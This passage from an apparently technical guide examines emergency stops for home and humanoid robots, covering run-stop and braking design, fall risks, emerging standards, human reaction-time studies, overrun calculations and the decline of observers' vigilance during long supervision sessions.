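Stretch's run-stop lies between these designs. Hello Robot says that it blocks the motion controller in firmware, the low-level software that drives the motors. It should therefore work even if the policy crashes, but it depends on the firmware and its electronics. A failed motor control board might disable it, whereas the two-channel stop on a Universal Robots arm is built to survive a single fault. This is one clear difference between the run-stop and an industrial emergency stop. Hello Robot says the two are not equivalent, but its only explanation is that the run-stop gives no safety guarantees.

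Stretch starts up with motion enabled, so a run-stop may not survive a restart, whereas an industrial emergency stop stays engaged until someone resets it. On the older Stretch RE1, the run-stop pauses only the base, lift and arm, according to Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide*. The guide doesn't list the wrist or gripper, which matters if the gripper is holding someone's finger.

### How long braking takes

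A robot needs time and distance to stop after it receives the stop signal. If it is moving at speed v and slows at a steady rate a, it stops in time v/a and travels v²/(2a) while braking. With a deceleration of 1 m/s², a robot moving at 0.5 m/s stops in half a second and travels 12.5 cm. At 1 m/s, it takes one second and travels 50 cm. Halving the speed therefore cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and few improvements to the button could shorten the stopping distance as much.

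Braking harder also shortens the stopping distance, but a tall robot may tip over. If its centre of mass is at height h and a horizontal distance b behind the front wheels, it starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds about g × b/h, where g is 9.8 m/s². With b = 20 cm and h = 80 cm, the limit is about 2.5 m/s². Lifting a heavy pan raises the centre of mass and may also move it forward, and both lower the limit. Stretch restricts fast driving when its lift is high, so it is moving more slowly when someone stops it.

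These figures assume working brakes. If a stop cuts the power to wheels that turn freely, the robot coasts. The NimbRo robot's wireless stop removes power from the base so that people can push the 140 kg machine out of the way. This helps when the robot blocks a doorway, but on a wheelchair ramp the robot could roll away.

### What a stopped arm does

A wheeled robot that freezes upright on a level floor is usually safe unless it blocks an exit. But when the power goes off, an arm without brakes may sag, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed may drop what it is holding. If the robot is carrying boiling water, keeping hold of it matters as much as stopping quickly. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, cite guidance in an ISO technical report that loss of power should not cause a robot to lose its load.

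Brakes that hold a load in place may also keep a person's hand trapped. The NimbRo robot's remote operator wears a pair of powered arms with two kinds of stop. One cuts the power, and mechanical brakes lock every joint. The other makes the arms hold their position, but a helper can press a button and move them by hand. The second is better for freeing someone, provided the control software still works.

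Stretch's main joints have low gear ratios, so a person can push them back when the power is off. This matters because the lift could in theory push with more than 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kg, although software normally limits the force. Before the first session, the observer should practise freeing a soft object from the stopped arm. If the brakes won't release, the observer needs to learn that before someone's wrist is caught in the gripper.

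A stop can also cut off the observer's view. The hardware button on the NimbRo robot disconnects the battery, which shuts down the cameras and computer along with the motors. Someone in the same room can still see what happened, but a remote observer would see a blank screen and couldn't tell whether anyone was hurt. Athena's stop board controls power only to the motors, and a remotely supervised home robot should do the same. When someone presses its stop, the NimbRo robot also changes its floor lights and turns the remote operator's view red, so people are less likely to mistake the stop for a crash and restart the robot.

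Both teams built a gentle stop that keeps power on and a hard one that cuts it. An observer shouldn't have to choose between them in an emergency. One large button should trigger whichever stop is safer for that robot and task, with the other kept for when there is time to think.

### Humanoids that fall when they lose power

A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. In a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller write that current humanoids average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight. They warn that a humanoid that fails could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person underneath it.

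Locking the joints does not solve the problem. A fixed factory arm is safe with its joints braked and its power off, but the report says designers must assume that a humanoid in a locked pose is unstable. If the robot is modelled as a stiff, uniform rod 163 cm long that pivots at its feet and starts five degrees off vertical, it takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor, and its head lands at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A real robot with loose joints would probably crumple at the knees and land less hard, but nobody would control where its 66 kg landed.

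The report proposes a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0:** it cuts power to everything at once.
- **Level 1:** its brakes absorb the energy of its movement.
- **Level 2:** it curls up to endanger a smaller area, regardless of what is around it.
- **Level 3:** it checks its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state. A variant keeps enough power in the joints to do this even if the main supply fails.
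- **Level 4:** it always moves in such a way that a sudden loss of power would not endanger anyone, for instance by staying in a pose from which it would collapse away from people.

The scale rates a robot by the best behaviour it can achieve, so a humanoid rated at level 3 may sit down neatly when someone presses the button but still collapse when its battery fails. Buyers should ask separately what the robot does in each case.

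Some humanoids are already designed to lower themselves. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a workplace robot unveiled in September 2026, detects people nearby and can avoid them, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. An emergency-stop button could trigger the same kind of movement and cut the power once the robot is down.

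Sitting down takes a robot about 0.8 seconds if its hips drop 50 cm, speeding up and then slowing down at 0.3 g. If it first has to finish a step that takes half a second, the total is 1.3 seconds, about as long as the fall in the rod model. The robot reaches the floor at low speed, but if it was walking, it may have moved another 25 cm by then. If its hand is moving towards someone's face, cutting the power immediately would stop the motors driving the hand sooner, but at the risk of dropping the robot on that person.

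The movement a robot makes as it stops can also cause harm. For example, a robot that sits down without checking behind it could sit on a dog. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards, but a moving humanoid may have to step, recoil or swing its arms to reach a stable position.

Sitting safely also requires working balance software, which seems to conflict with the rule that a stop should not depend on software. The solution is to separate the balance controller from the policy. The button would block all commands from the policy, a simpler and independent controller would lower the robot, and a hardware timer would cut the power after a fixed time even if the controller had failed. This design can still fail in more ways than a switch in a power line. Factory safety ratings count dangerous failures per hour, which works well for simple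 circuits, but whether a humanoid gets down safely also depends on its pose, the floor and whether anything pushes it. Prather and Keller therefore want standard tests that deliberately unbalance a robot and measure how often it recovers, how long it takes and how hard it lands.

Until such tests exist, distance is the best protection. The report's example is a zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its direction of movement. For an average humanoid, that is a circle more than three metres across, which would fill many living rooms. An observer staying outside this fall zone needs a wireless stop, because a button on the robot's chest is in the middle of it.

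### Standards for balancing robots

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a technology company in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. In 2026, the text was still a committee draft, awaiting a wider round of comments and voting and then final approval. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project, begun in January 2026, to produce a European version.

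The forthcoming standard will not cover home robots. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it refers readers to other standards, such as the one for care robots, for household machines. But Prather and Keller found that the care-robot standard deals with stability mainly by referring to wheelchair tests, which do not consider machines that have to balance themselves. Neither standard therefore adequately covers a self-balancing humanoid in a home.

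China may fill part of the gap. Xinhua (2026) reported on 2 December, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that the industry ministry would consult on plans for a set of mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety. These are only plans, so they do not yet require a humanoid to respond in any particular way when someone presses its stop button.

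## Working out whether a stop can come in time

When a robot arm swings towards a lamp, the observer has limited time to stop it. The signal delay and braking time depend on the stop device and the robot. The observer's own delay is often the longest part of the total, and it is much harder to predict.

### The three parts of a reaction

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, split the reaction time T into three parts:

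T = Tp + Td + Tm

They had in mind factory workers who stand close to an arm and program it with a teach pendant, a handheld controller for moving the robot. The same parts apply to someone watching a robot load a dishwasher.

Tp is the time the person watching takes to see that the robot is moving and recognise the movement as possibly dangerous. It is typically 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, but a small arm, poor contrast or a distracting task can lengthen it.

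Td is the time it takes to decide whether to press. Helander and Karwan (1987) treat it as a constant that differs from person to person in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, a longer account of the model. In a home, Td probably also differs from one movement to the next, since a gripper heading for a wine glass may be about to pick it up or knock it over.

Tm is the time it takes to move the hand to the button. The model calculates it with a version of Fitts' law, a formula for how long people take to hit a target:

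Tm = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. If the hand is 30 cm from a button 4 cm wide, D/S is 7.5. Adding 0.5 gives 8, and log₂ 8 is 3, so the movement takes 0.21 to 0.36 seconds. If the hand is 6 cm away, it takes 0.07 to 0.12 seconds.

The formula fails when the hand is already on the button, because D is then zero and the answer is negative. In that case, only the time to push a finger down counts. The formula also doesn't cover buttons that the observer has to walk to. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a machine-safety standard that assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, walking to a button two metres away adds 1.25 seconds, more than all three parts of an alert person's reaction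 combined.

The time available before an arm makes contact is its distance d divided by its approach speed v, so an arm 50 cm away that approaches at 25 cm/s makes contact after two seconds. (The published paper has this fraction upside down, as v/d.) The observer can fail by pressing too late or by deciding that the movement is harmless, and Helander and colleagues add the two probabilities to get the total risk. A faster button reduces only the probability of pressing too late.

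### Timing people at the button

To try out the model, Helander and colleagues tested nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a robot arm moved to a target and back 20 to 30 times. On three of those movements, chosen at random, it went past the target, and the man had to hit an emergency button.

At 15 cm/s, the arm went an average of 6 cm too far, which corresponds to a reaction time of about 0.4 seconds. The reaction time was 0.31 seconds at 25 cm/s and about 0.25 seconds at 45 cm/s, where the arm went 10.9 cm too far. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because the men noticed a fast overshoot sooner than a slow one.

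The relationship between speed and overrun was a straight line. Using the two end points, it is roughly

overrun = 3.5 cm + 0.16 s × speed

The men may have had to see the arm go about 3.5 cm too far before they were sure, and then needed another 0.16 seconds. That is very quick, but they knew exactly where the arm should stop and were waiting for it to miss. If the same pattern holds below 15 cm/s, which the pilot did not test, the overrun would be at least about 3.5 cm however slowly the robot moved. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) similarly suggests that the main problem with a slow robot may be whether people detect its unexpected movement at all.

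In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed only the hand movement. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 watched an industrial robot with three fingers resting on a touch pad. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of the pad and pressed a stop button on a mock teach pendant. Timing started when the fingers left the pad, so the results exclude the time spent noticing and deciding. Collins tested ten button positions and two button sizes.

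The average reach took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds. Buttons on the front of the pendant were the fastest to press, and one-inch buttons were about 7% faster than half-inch ones. For a button three inches from the hand, Fitts' law predicts that halving the width adds 0.06 to 0.11 seconds, but the measured differences were only 0.002 to 0.017 seconds. A fingertip is about half an inch wide, which may be why the smaller buttons slowed people so little.

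The best and worst buttons differed by 0.06 seconds, in which time an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 3 cm. That distance matters when a robot is working near someone's face. For most other chores, whether the observer is holding the device matters far more.

Conditions in the room affect the other parts of the reaction. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested five students and four industrial workers. The robot travelled farther before they stopped it when it moved faster, when they had a more demanding task to do at the same time, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. It also travelled farther in very dim light (10 lux), but brightening the room beyond 100 lux made no difference. Poor contrast between the arm and its background increased the distance more at higher speeds. Beauchamp also varied the noise level, but his summary reports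 no effect.

For a household, this means switching on the lights before a robot goes down a dark hallway and avoiding a white robot arm in a white kitchen. Bright tape around the gripper would also help and would cost almost nothing.

*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* tested nine men aged 20 to 30 and recorded both how far the robot went and how often the men failed to respond. Average reaction times leave out such failures, because there is no reaction time to record when someone never presses the button. An observer could average 0.4 seconds and still miss one dangerous movement in five.

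### Where the 25 and 14 cm/s limits come from

These experiments were part of an argument about how fast a robot should move when a worker is next to it. A 1986 American industry standard set the limit at 25 cm/s, and ISO adopted it. Helander and Karwan call the figure "clearly arbitrary" and report that members of the committees recognised this. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, suggested 25 cm/s as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it.

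Japan's recommended speed of 14 cm/s did come from an experiment, which Sugimoto and colleagues carried out in 1984. Their subjects were seven male students, three women and one older person. Each of them pressed a button on a teach pendant to raise an arm, but the arm came towards them, as though they had pressed the wrong button. According to Helander and Karwan, they stopped it by releasing the button, which requires no reach at all. (The shorter conference paper has them pushing a stop button.)

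The average time was 0.53 seconds. To allow for slower people, the researchers used 1.42 seconds, which is two standard deviations above the average. At 14 cm/s, an arm travels about 20 cm in that time. They assumed that workers keep their faces 20 to 30 cm from the robot to see what it is doing, so the arm would stop just short of them. At 25 cm/s, it would travel 36 cm and hit them.

The calculation is reasonable, but the margin is thinner than it looks. The standard deviation is about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. Since nobody can react in less than zero time, most of that spread must come from a few very slow responses. About one response in 44 would take longer than 1.42 seconds if the times followed a bell curve, but about one in 23 would if they followed a lognormal, a lopsided curve that often fits reaction times. The calculation also leaves out the distance the arm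 travels while braking.

Beauchamp used the same assumption about where people keep their faces and arrived at 17 cm/s, for robots without a hold-to-run control.

People are also poor at judging how close they can safely get to a slow robot. In experiments by Nagamachi that Helander and Karwan describe, students stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s, but only 1.3 cm when it moved at 14 cm/s. The slow arm would have covered that gap in 0.09 seconds, well before anyone could have stopped it. The students may have trusted that they were safe in a university laboratory, but people might trust a robot in their living room just as much.

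All of these limits were for workers within arm's reach of a factory robot. An arm limited to 14 cm/s takes about seven seconds to cross a metre of worktop, so such a limit would make slow household robots even slower. A home robot could reasonably move faster in an empty room and keep to the limit only near people.

### Older observers, second tasks and touch

A retired person supervising a robot at home differs in many ways from a student in a laboratory. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. They held a button and pressed it when a medium-sized industrial arm started to move. Depending on the test, they watched the arm or kept a hand on it. In some tests, they also read numbers aloud from a screen or added one to each digit.

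| Condition | Aged 64–75 | Aged 22–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the robot | 263 ± 80 ms | 237 ± 84 ms |
| Watching the robot and reading numbers | 377 ± 92 ms | 310 ± 66 ms |
| Touching the robot and reading numbers | 296 ± 81 ms | 225 ± 77 ms |
| Touching the robot and adding to digits | 440 ± 141 ms | 292 ± 91 ms |

The older people were not significantly slower than the younger group when they had nothing else to do, but the second task slowed them more. Age alone was still a poor guide to a person's speed, since three of the nine older people did not differ significantly from the younger group.

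Fukaya compared these times with a limit of 0.5 seconds, the time an arm moving at one metre per second takes to cover half a metre. To allow for slow responses, he used the value three standard deviations above the average. For people who were only watching, this was about 0.5 seconds in both groups. With the harder second task, it was 0.56 seconds for the young group and 0.86 seconds for the old group. A grandparent who can stop a robot in time when only watching it may therefore be too slow when also helping a child with arithmetic.

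In preliminary tests with a smaller robot, having the hand away from the button added about 0.3 seconds. Subjects who were touching the robot and had nothing else to do took 0.39 seconds with a hand at the button and 0.72 seconds with the hand away. When they were reading and the robot waited two or three minutes before it moved, the times rose to 0.61 and 0.92 seconds. Even a wait of two or three minutes slowed people who were only monitoring the robot, and home observers will often wait hours.

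Subjects who relied on hearing failed to notice 30% of the robot's movements from half a metre away and 50% from one metre. Modern home robots can also be quiet, so an observer who looks away and listens for the motors is likely to miss many movements.

People reacted faster to touch than to sight because they notice a moving robot pushing their hand, whatever they are doing. When a robot guides someone's arm into a sleeve, a caregiver could therefore rest one hand lightly on the robot and hold the emergency stop in the other. The robot would have to move slowly enough to stop within the distance it can push the caregiver's arm back.

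### What surprise adds

The main experiments described so far had 63 participants in total, most of them young and most of them men. Nearly all had a hand on or near the button. They knew that the robot would misbehave, usually within seconds or minutes, and what the fault would look like. A home observer may have a hand on the button but has none of the other advantages.

Drivers react faster when they expect a signal. If they know when and where it will appear, they can notice it and move a foot to the brake in about 0.7 seconds. They take about 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moves into their path. A thumb on a stop button has less far to travel than a foot, but drivers have years of practice in recognising road hazards, and almost nobody has years of practice in watching home robots. About 1.5 seconds therefore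 seems a fair working figure for a surprised home observer.

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, studied people who did not know a robot would make a mistake. Twenty-three participants believed they had taught an arm to unpack a crate, and the arm then dropped a box of pasta. Their faces changed after 0.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68 seconds. Two showed no visible reaction but said afterwards they had noticed the error.

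Nobody had to press anything in this study. Adding 0.2 to 0.35 seconds to reach a button would bring the average to 0.7 or 0.85 seconds, not counting any time to decide. Even those totals are optimistic, because timing started only when someone reviewing the video was completely certain that the error was happening. The wide spread matters more than the average, since a person one standard deviation slower would need about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds in all.

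A dropped box is an obvious error, but in real traffic, evidence that something is wrong often builds up gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that this makes reactions difficult to time, because there is often no clear moment at which to start the clock. One proposal is to start timing when the first surprising evidence appears.

Home robots cause the same difficulty, because the beginning of a dangerous movement can look normal. In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) describe workshops in which dancers improvised with robot arms while two team members stood by with emergency stops. Once, an arm replayed the wrong recording and moved surprisingly close to a table, and the operator stopped it. The movement would have been fine at another time, so an observer who did not know which recording was supposed to play would have had no reason to react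 until the arm was near the table.

Some observers also wait on purpose, a delay that no formula for reaction time includes. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a participant supervising a mobile robot waited 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible in that case, but the habit could be dangerous if the robot is stuck against a person.

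Tiredness slows people further. According to *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration*, the safety standards for collaborative robots treat the operator's ability as constant, without accounting for the effect of fatigue on reaction time. A calculation for a late-evening session should not use reaction times measured in the morning, even if they come from the same person.

### People and humanoids

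Newer experiments with humanoids measure only parts of the problem. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a 1.18-metre-tall humanoid walked towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s. The participants, whose average age was 25, clicked a mouse when the robot reached the limit of their comfort.

With its arms down, the robot stopped an average of 62 cm from the chair in a narrow room and 66 cm in a wider one. With its arms stretched out in front, the average was 98 cm in both. The researchers measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair after the robot had stopped. The distances therefore reflect the combined effects of the person's decision, the click, the signal delay and the braking, so they can't be used to work out a reaction time. The participants also chose when to stop the robot, whereas an observer in an emergency has to react to events.

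The experiment is more useful as evidence of how close people let a robot come. With its arms stretched out, the robot reached 45 cm farther, but people stopped it only 31 to 36 cm farther away. Allowing for the robot's shape, its hands therefore ended up 9 to 14 cm closer to them than its body did when the arms were down. An observer who stops a robot only when its closeness begins to feel uncomfortable may already have let its hands get too close.

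Ding and colleagues measured the robot's share of the stopping time on a Unitree G1, another small humanoid. After receiving a stop command, it took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced halt. It takes longest when the command arrives mid-step, because the robot has to put its foot down first. When the researchers interrupted communication in 12 trials, the robot stood still after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell. But with so few trials, the true fall rate for such stops could be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

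Their system used a light curtain, a row of beams that takes up to 11 milliseconds to detect someone crossing it. They put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds. This includes 39 milliseconds for the radio message, but the message can take up to 192 milliseconds before the system times out, which would raise the total to almost 1.3 seconds. If a person, rather than a light curtain, has to notice the danger, the total rises to between 1.5 and nearly 3 seconds.

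### Adding up the overrun distance

Etherton added the robot's controller and brakes to the three human parts. With the signal delay included, the distance the robot travels after a dangerous movement begins is

overrun = speed × (reaction time + signal delay) + braking distance

The robot keeps moving at full speed until the stop signal arrives, then slows down. If it slows at a steady rate, its braking distance is half its initial speed multiplied by its braking time.

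Take an arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes in 0.2 seconds, so that its braking distance is 5 cm. An alert observer who is expecting trouble reacts in 0.4 seconds and has a stop device with a delay of 0.05 seconds:

0.5 × (0.4 + 0.05) + 0.05 = 0.275 m, or about 0.28 m

A surprised observer reacts in 1.5 seconds and uses a slower connection, with a delay of 0.3 seconds:

0.5 × (1.5 + 0.3) + 0.05 = 0.95 m

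The same arm travels 95 cm, more than three times as far. It moves 75 cm while the observer reacts, 15 cm while the signal reaches it and 5 cm while it brakes. Even brakes that stopped it instantly would shorten the total by only 5 cm, compared with almost half a metre from halving the arm's speed.

For a humanoid, the halt itself adds much more to the stopping distance. Suppose one walks at 0.4 m/s, with a signal delay of 0.1 seconds, and takes a full second to halt. It may have to finish a step, so the cautious assumption is that it keeps its speed for that second. It would then travel 0.6 metres if the observer is alert and 1.04 metres if the observer is surprised. The second distance is longer than the average distance at which people in the comfort experiment chose to stop a humanoid.

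People move too. If a child runs at 1 m/s towards the arm in the first example while the arm swings towards the child, the gap closes at 1.5 m/s, which is 2.7 metres in the 1.8 seconds before a surprised observer's stop takes effect. An observer with small children nearby needs to stop the robot when a child starts running, rather than wait for the arm to do something wrong.

Some accidents continue after the robot has stopped. A cup that falls from a counter 0.9 metres high lands after √(2 × 0.9/9.8) = 0.43 seconds. An alert observer would barely have pressed the button by then, and stopping the arm would not stop the fall. To prevent it, the robot has to stop while the arm is still pushing the cup along the counter.

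Suppose the cup can slide 20 cm before it tips over the edge, and the arm pushes it at 0.25 m/s. If the brakes slow the arm at the same rate as before, an alert observer would stop it after 12.5 cm, with the cup still on the counter. A surprised observer would stop it after 46 cm, too late to keep the cup from falling.

### Finding a safe speed or distance

The same sum can show how fast a robot may move in a given space. Let d be the free distance between the robot and whatever it might hit, T the reaction time plus the signal delay, and a the rate at which the robot slows down. The highest speed at which the stop comes just in time is

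v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

The table uses the two observers from the arm example and the same brakes, which slow the arm at 2.5 m/s².

| Free distance | Highest speed, alert observer | Highest speed, surprised observer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 11 cm/s | 3 cm/s |
| 20 cm | 38 cm/s | 11 cm/s |
| 50 cm | 82 cm/s | 27 cm/s |
| 1 m | 138 cm/s | 52 cm/s |

These speeds leave no margin and are based on typical reaction times. Many surprised people will take longer than 1.5 seconds to react. Anyone using the table to set a real robot's speed should start from the right-hand column and reduce that value, perhaps by half.

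If the speed is fixed, the first formula gives the minimum free space needed to stop in time. A surprised observer needs at least 46 cm at the American limit of 25 cm/s, and at least 26 cm at the Japanese limit of 14 cm/s.

At very short distances, slowing the robot may no longer help an observer stop it in time. The men in Helander's pilot seemed to need about 3.5 cm of wrong movement before they reacted. If that is also true of slower arms, an observer could not reliably stop a spoon before it went 3 cm too far, however slowly it moved. A feeding robot therefore needs soft utensils and limits on its force, even with an attentive caregiver beside it.

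### Which household hazards a person can stop

To stop a robot that brakes in 0.2 seconds, an alert observer needs about half a second between the first sign of danger and the harm, and a typical surprised observer needs about two seconds. With less than half a second, a person cannot stop the robot in time. With four seconds or more, a person who is watching usually can. Between those limits, the outcome depends on the person and the moment. The four-second threshold is a judgment, set at twice the time a surprised observer needs. All of these times are longer for a humanoid that takes a second to halt.

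The speeds and distances below are illustrations.

| Hazard | Time available | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot heads for the stairs from 2 m away at 0.3 m/s | 6.7 s | Yes |
| Robot carries a basket towards a glass door 2.5 m away at 0.5 m/s | 5 s | Yes |
| Humanoid walks towards someone on the floor 1 m away at 0.4 m/s | 2.5 s | Perhaps |
| Arm sweeps towards a vase 40 cm away at 0.3 m/s | 1.3 s | Perhaps |
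| Arm swings towards someone's head from 50 cm away at 0.5 m/s | 1 s | Perhaps |
| Cup falls from the counter | 0.43 s | No |
| Gripper closes the last 4 cm onto a finger at 10 cm/s | 0.4 s | No |
| Spoon goes 3 cm too far into the mouth at 10 cm/s | 0.3 s | No |
| Wiping arm drifts the last 5 cm into a stove knob at 20 cm/s | 0.25 s | No |

The time to react starts when the danger becomes recognisable. In the stove knob example, the arm may have been near the knob for a minute, but it was only wiping the worktop until the last few centimetres. Counting the whole minute as time to react would put this hazard in the wrong group.

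Extra time also does not help if stopping the robot does not end the danger, as when a robot freezes while pouring from a kettle or when a humanoid has already lost its balance.

Households can move many hazards into a safer group. Slowing the arm near the vase from 0.3 to 0.1 m/s gives the observer four seconds instead of 1.3, and moving the vase to another room removes the hazard. Before a session, it helps to walk the robot's route and estimate how far the robot will be from each fragile or dangerous object when a mistake first becomes visible. The button will not protect an object if that distance is only a few centimetres.

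## Keeping the observer attentive through long, uneventful sessions

A surprised observer needs about two seconds to stop a robot arm, even if they are already looking at it. Keeping watch is easy when the robot makes a mistake every few minutes, but it gets harder as the robot improves, because the observer has less to do and less reason to expect the next movement to be dangerous.

### How rarely a robot can go wrong

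In *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals*, Dennler, Cain and colleagues (2023) used a robot arm to measure how much stroke survivors use their weaker arm. The robot held a button at different points in front of a seated person, who reached out to press it. Each set of up to 100 reaches took about 20 minutes, and a robotics specialist attended every session in case something failed. In more than 8,000 reaches, the robot left its intended workspace once, and the team quickly corrected the error.

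At that rate, the specialist would see one such fault in about 27 hours of watching. The estimate rests on a single event, so the true rate could be as high as one in 1,400 reaches. If the specialist had looked at a phone during one randomly chosen set, the chance of missing the fault would have been about one in 80. Otherwise, nothing would have gone wrong during that set, giving the specialist the false impression that looking at a phone does no harm.

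Dennler and colleagues measured the reaching in detail but did not measure the specialist's attention. Psychologists have mostly studied this kind of attention in laboratories, airports, clinics and cars, so applying their results to someone watching a home robot takes some guesswork.

Robots that run learned policies, such as Figure's humanoids, make many more mistakes than this one did. Most of those mistakes may be harmless, so dangerous movements can still be rare. With each harmless mistake, the observer learns not to press the button.

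### How watching gets worse with time

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators detected less the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. In his clock test, people spent two hours watching a pointer step around a dial and responded whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. It did so about 12 times in half an hour, among some 1,800 ordinary steps. Performance fell within the first half hour.

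People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review of possible remedies, cites a 15% drop in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

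Some home sessions are long enough that keeping the observer attentive matters. Henry Evans's 16 sessions with the PR2 robot averaged about 84 minutes. A 12-minute towel-folding trial is shorter, but an employee who watches one trial after another has to stay attentive for much longer than 12 minutes.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out that some studies find no decline in vigilance, and that the decline may be easier to see in a group's average than in any one person. A household therefore can't assume that a grandfather supervising the robot will be reliable for 20 minutes and unreliable after that.

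Researchers also disagree about why attention declines. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that sustained watching is hard, stressful mental work. On this view, people run short of mental resources because they can't recover during the task. The rival view is that the task demands so little that people start responding automatically and their minds drift. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes both views and cites experiments in which performance fell more when people also had to hold locations in memory, which supports the first view.

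The two views of why attention fades lead to opposite advice. If watching is exhausting, the observer needs rest and no other tasks, but if it is too dull, a small extra task might help. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds evidence that performance can suffer under both high and low demands, so either piece of advice can be taken too far.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Even a fresh observer tends to miss rare events. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

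At those rates, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 targets when targets are common and 3 when they are rare. A better robot would therefore still be safer overall, even if its observer became less reliable. But missed targets became only about 12 times rarer when targets became 50 times rarer. A company that made its robot's dangerous movements 50 times rarer would therefore overestimate the gain in safety if it assumed that the observer still caught 93% of them.

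*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say that one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. If observers of robots behave similarly, someone who sees an arm swing towards a lamp after hours of harmless swings will want more evidence before pressing the button. The true effect of rarity may be smaller than the average across these studies, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that unimpressive results went unpublished.

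Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on missed targets.

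The two explanations don't fit together well. Mind-wandering should make people worse at telling a T from an L, and the combined results show no reliable sign of that. But Dewis and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their thoughts, and both explanations could be partly right. An observer may be daydreaming when the arm starts to swing, then notice the movement but hesitate because the arm has never hit anything before.

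### How far the laboratory results apply

Laboratory tasks differ from real work and from one another. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, whereas a cancer screening image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A robot's dangerous movement falls between the two, since it may be visible for a second or two before it does any damage. Many laboratory watching tasks are also boring and undemanding, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how well their results carry over to places such as offices.

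Laboratory studies in which people learn after every answer whether they were right may exaggerate the problem for jobs in which people seldom find out what they missed. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback made people even more reluctant to report rare targets. In one experiment with road hazards and another with cancer cells, rarity made people more reluctant only when they received feedback. Earlier laboratory studies with radiologists had also produced mixed results.

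An observer at home, however, gets something like constant feedback, because whenever they leave the button alone and nothing breaks, they learn that this was the right choice. The experiments with feedback may therefore be the better guide to homes, even if they are a poor guide to airports.

Driving is probably the closest match to watching a home robot, because hazards develop in a moving scene and leave little time to respond. According to *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people miss rare road hazards more often than common ones, so the prospect of serious harm does not seem to be enough to keep them alert. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people took much longer to respond when half the scenes contained a hazard than when all of them did, even with a warning sound as the hazard appeared. The two averages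 came from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Even the lower of these hazard rates is far higher than anyone watching a household robot would see.

### The Tempe crash

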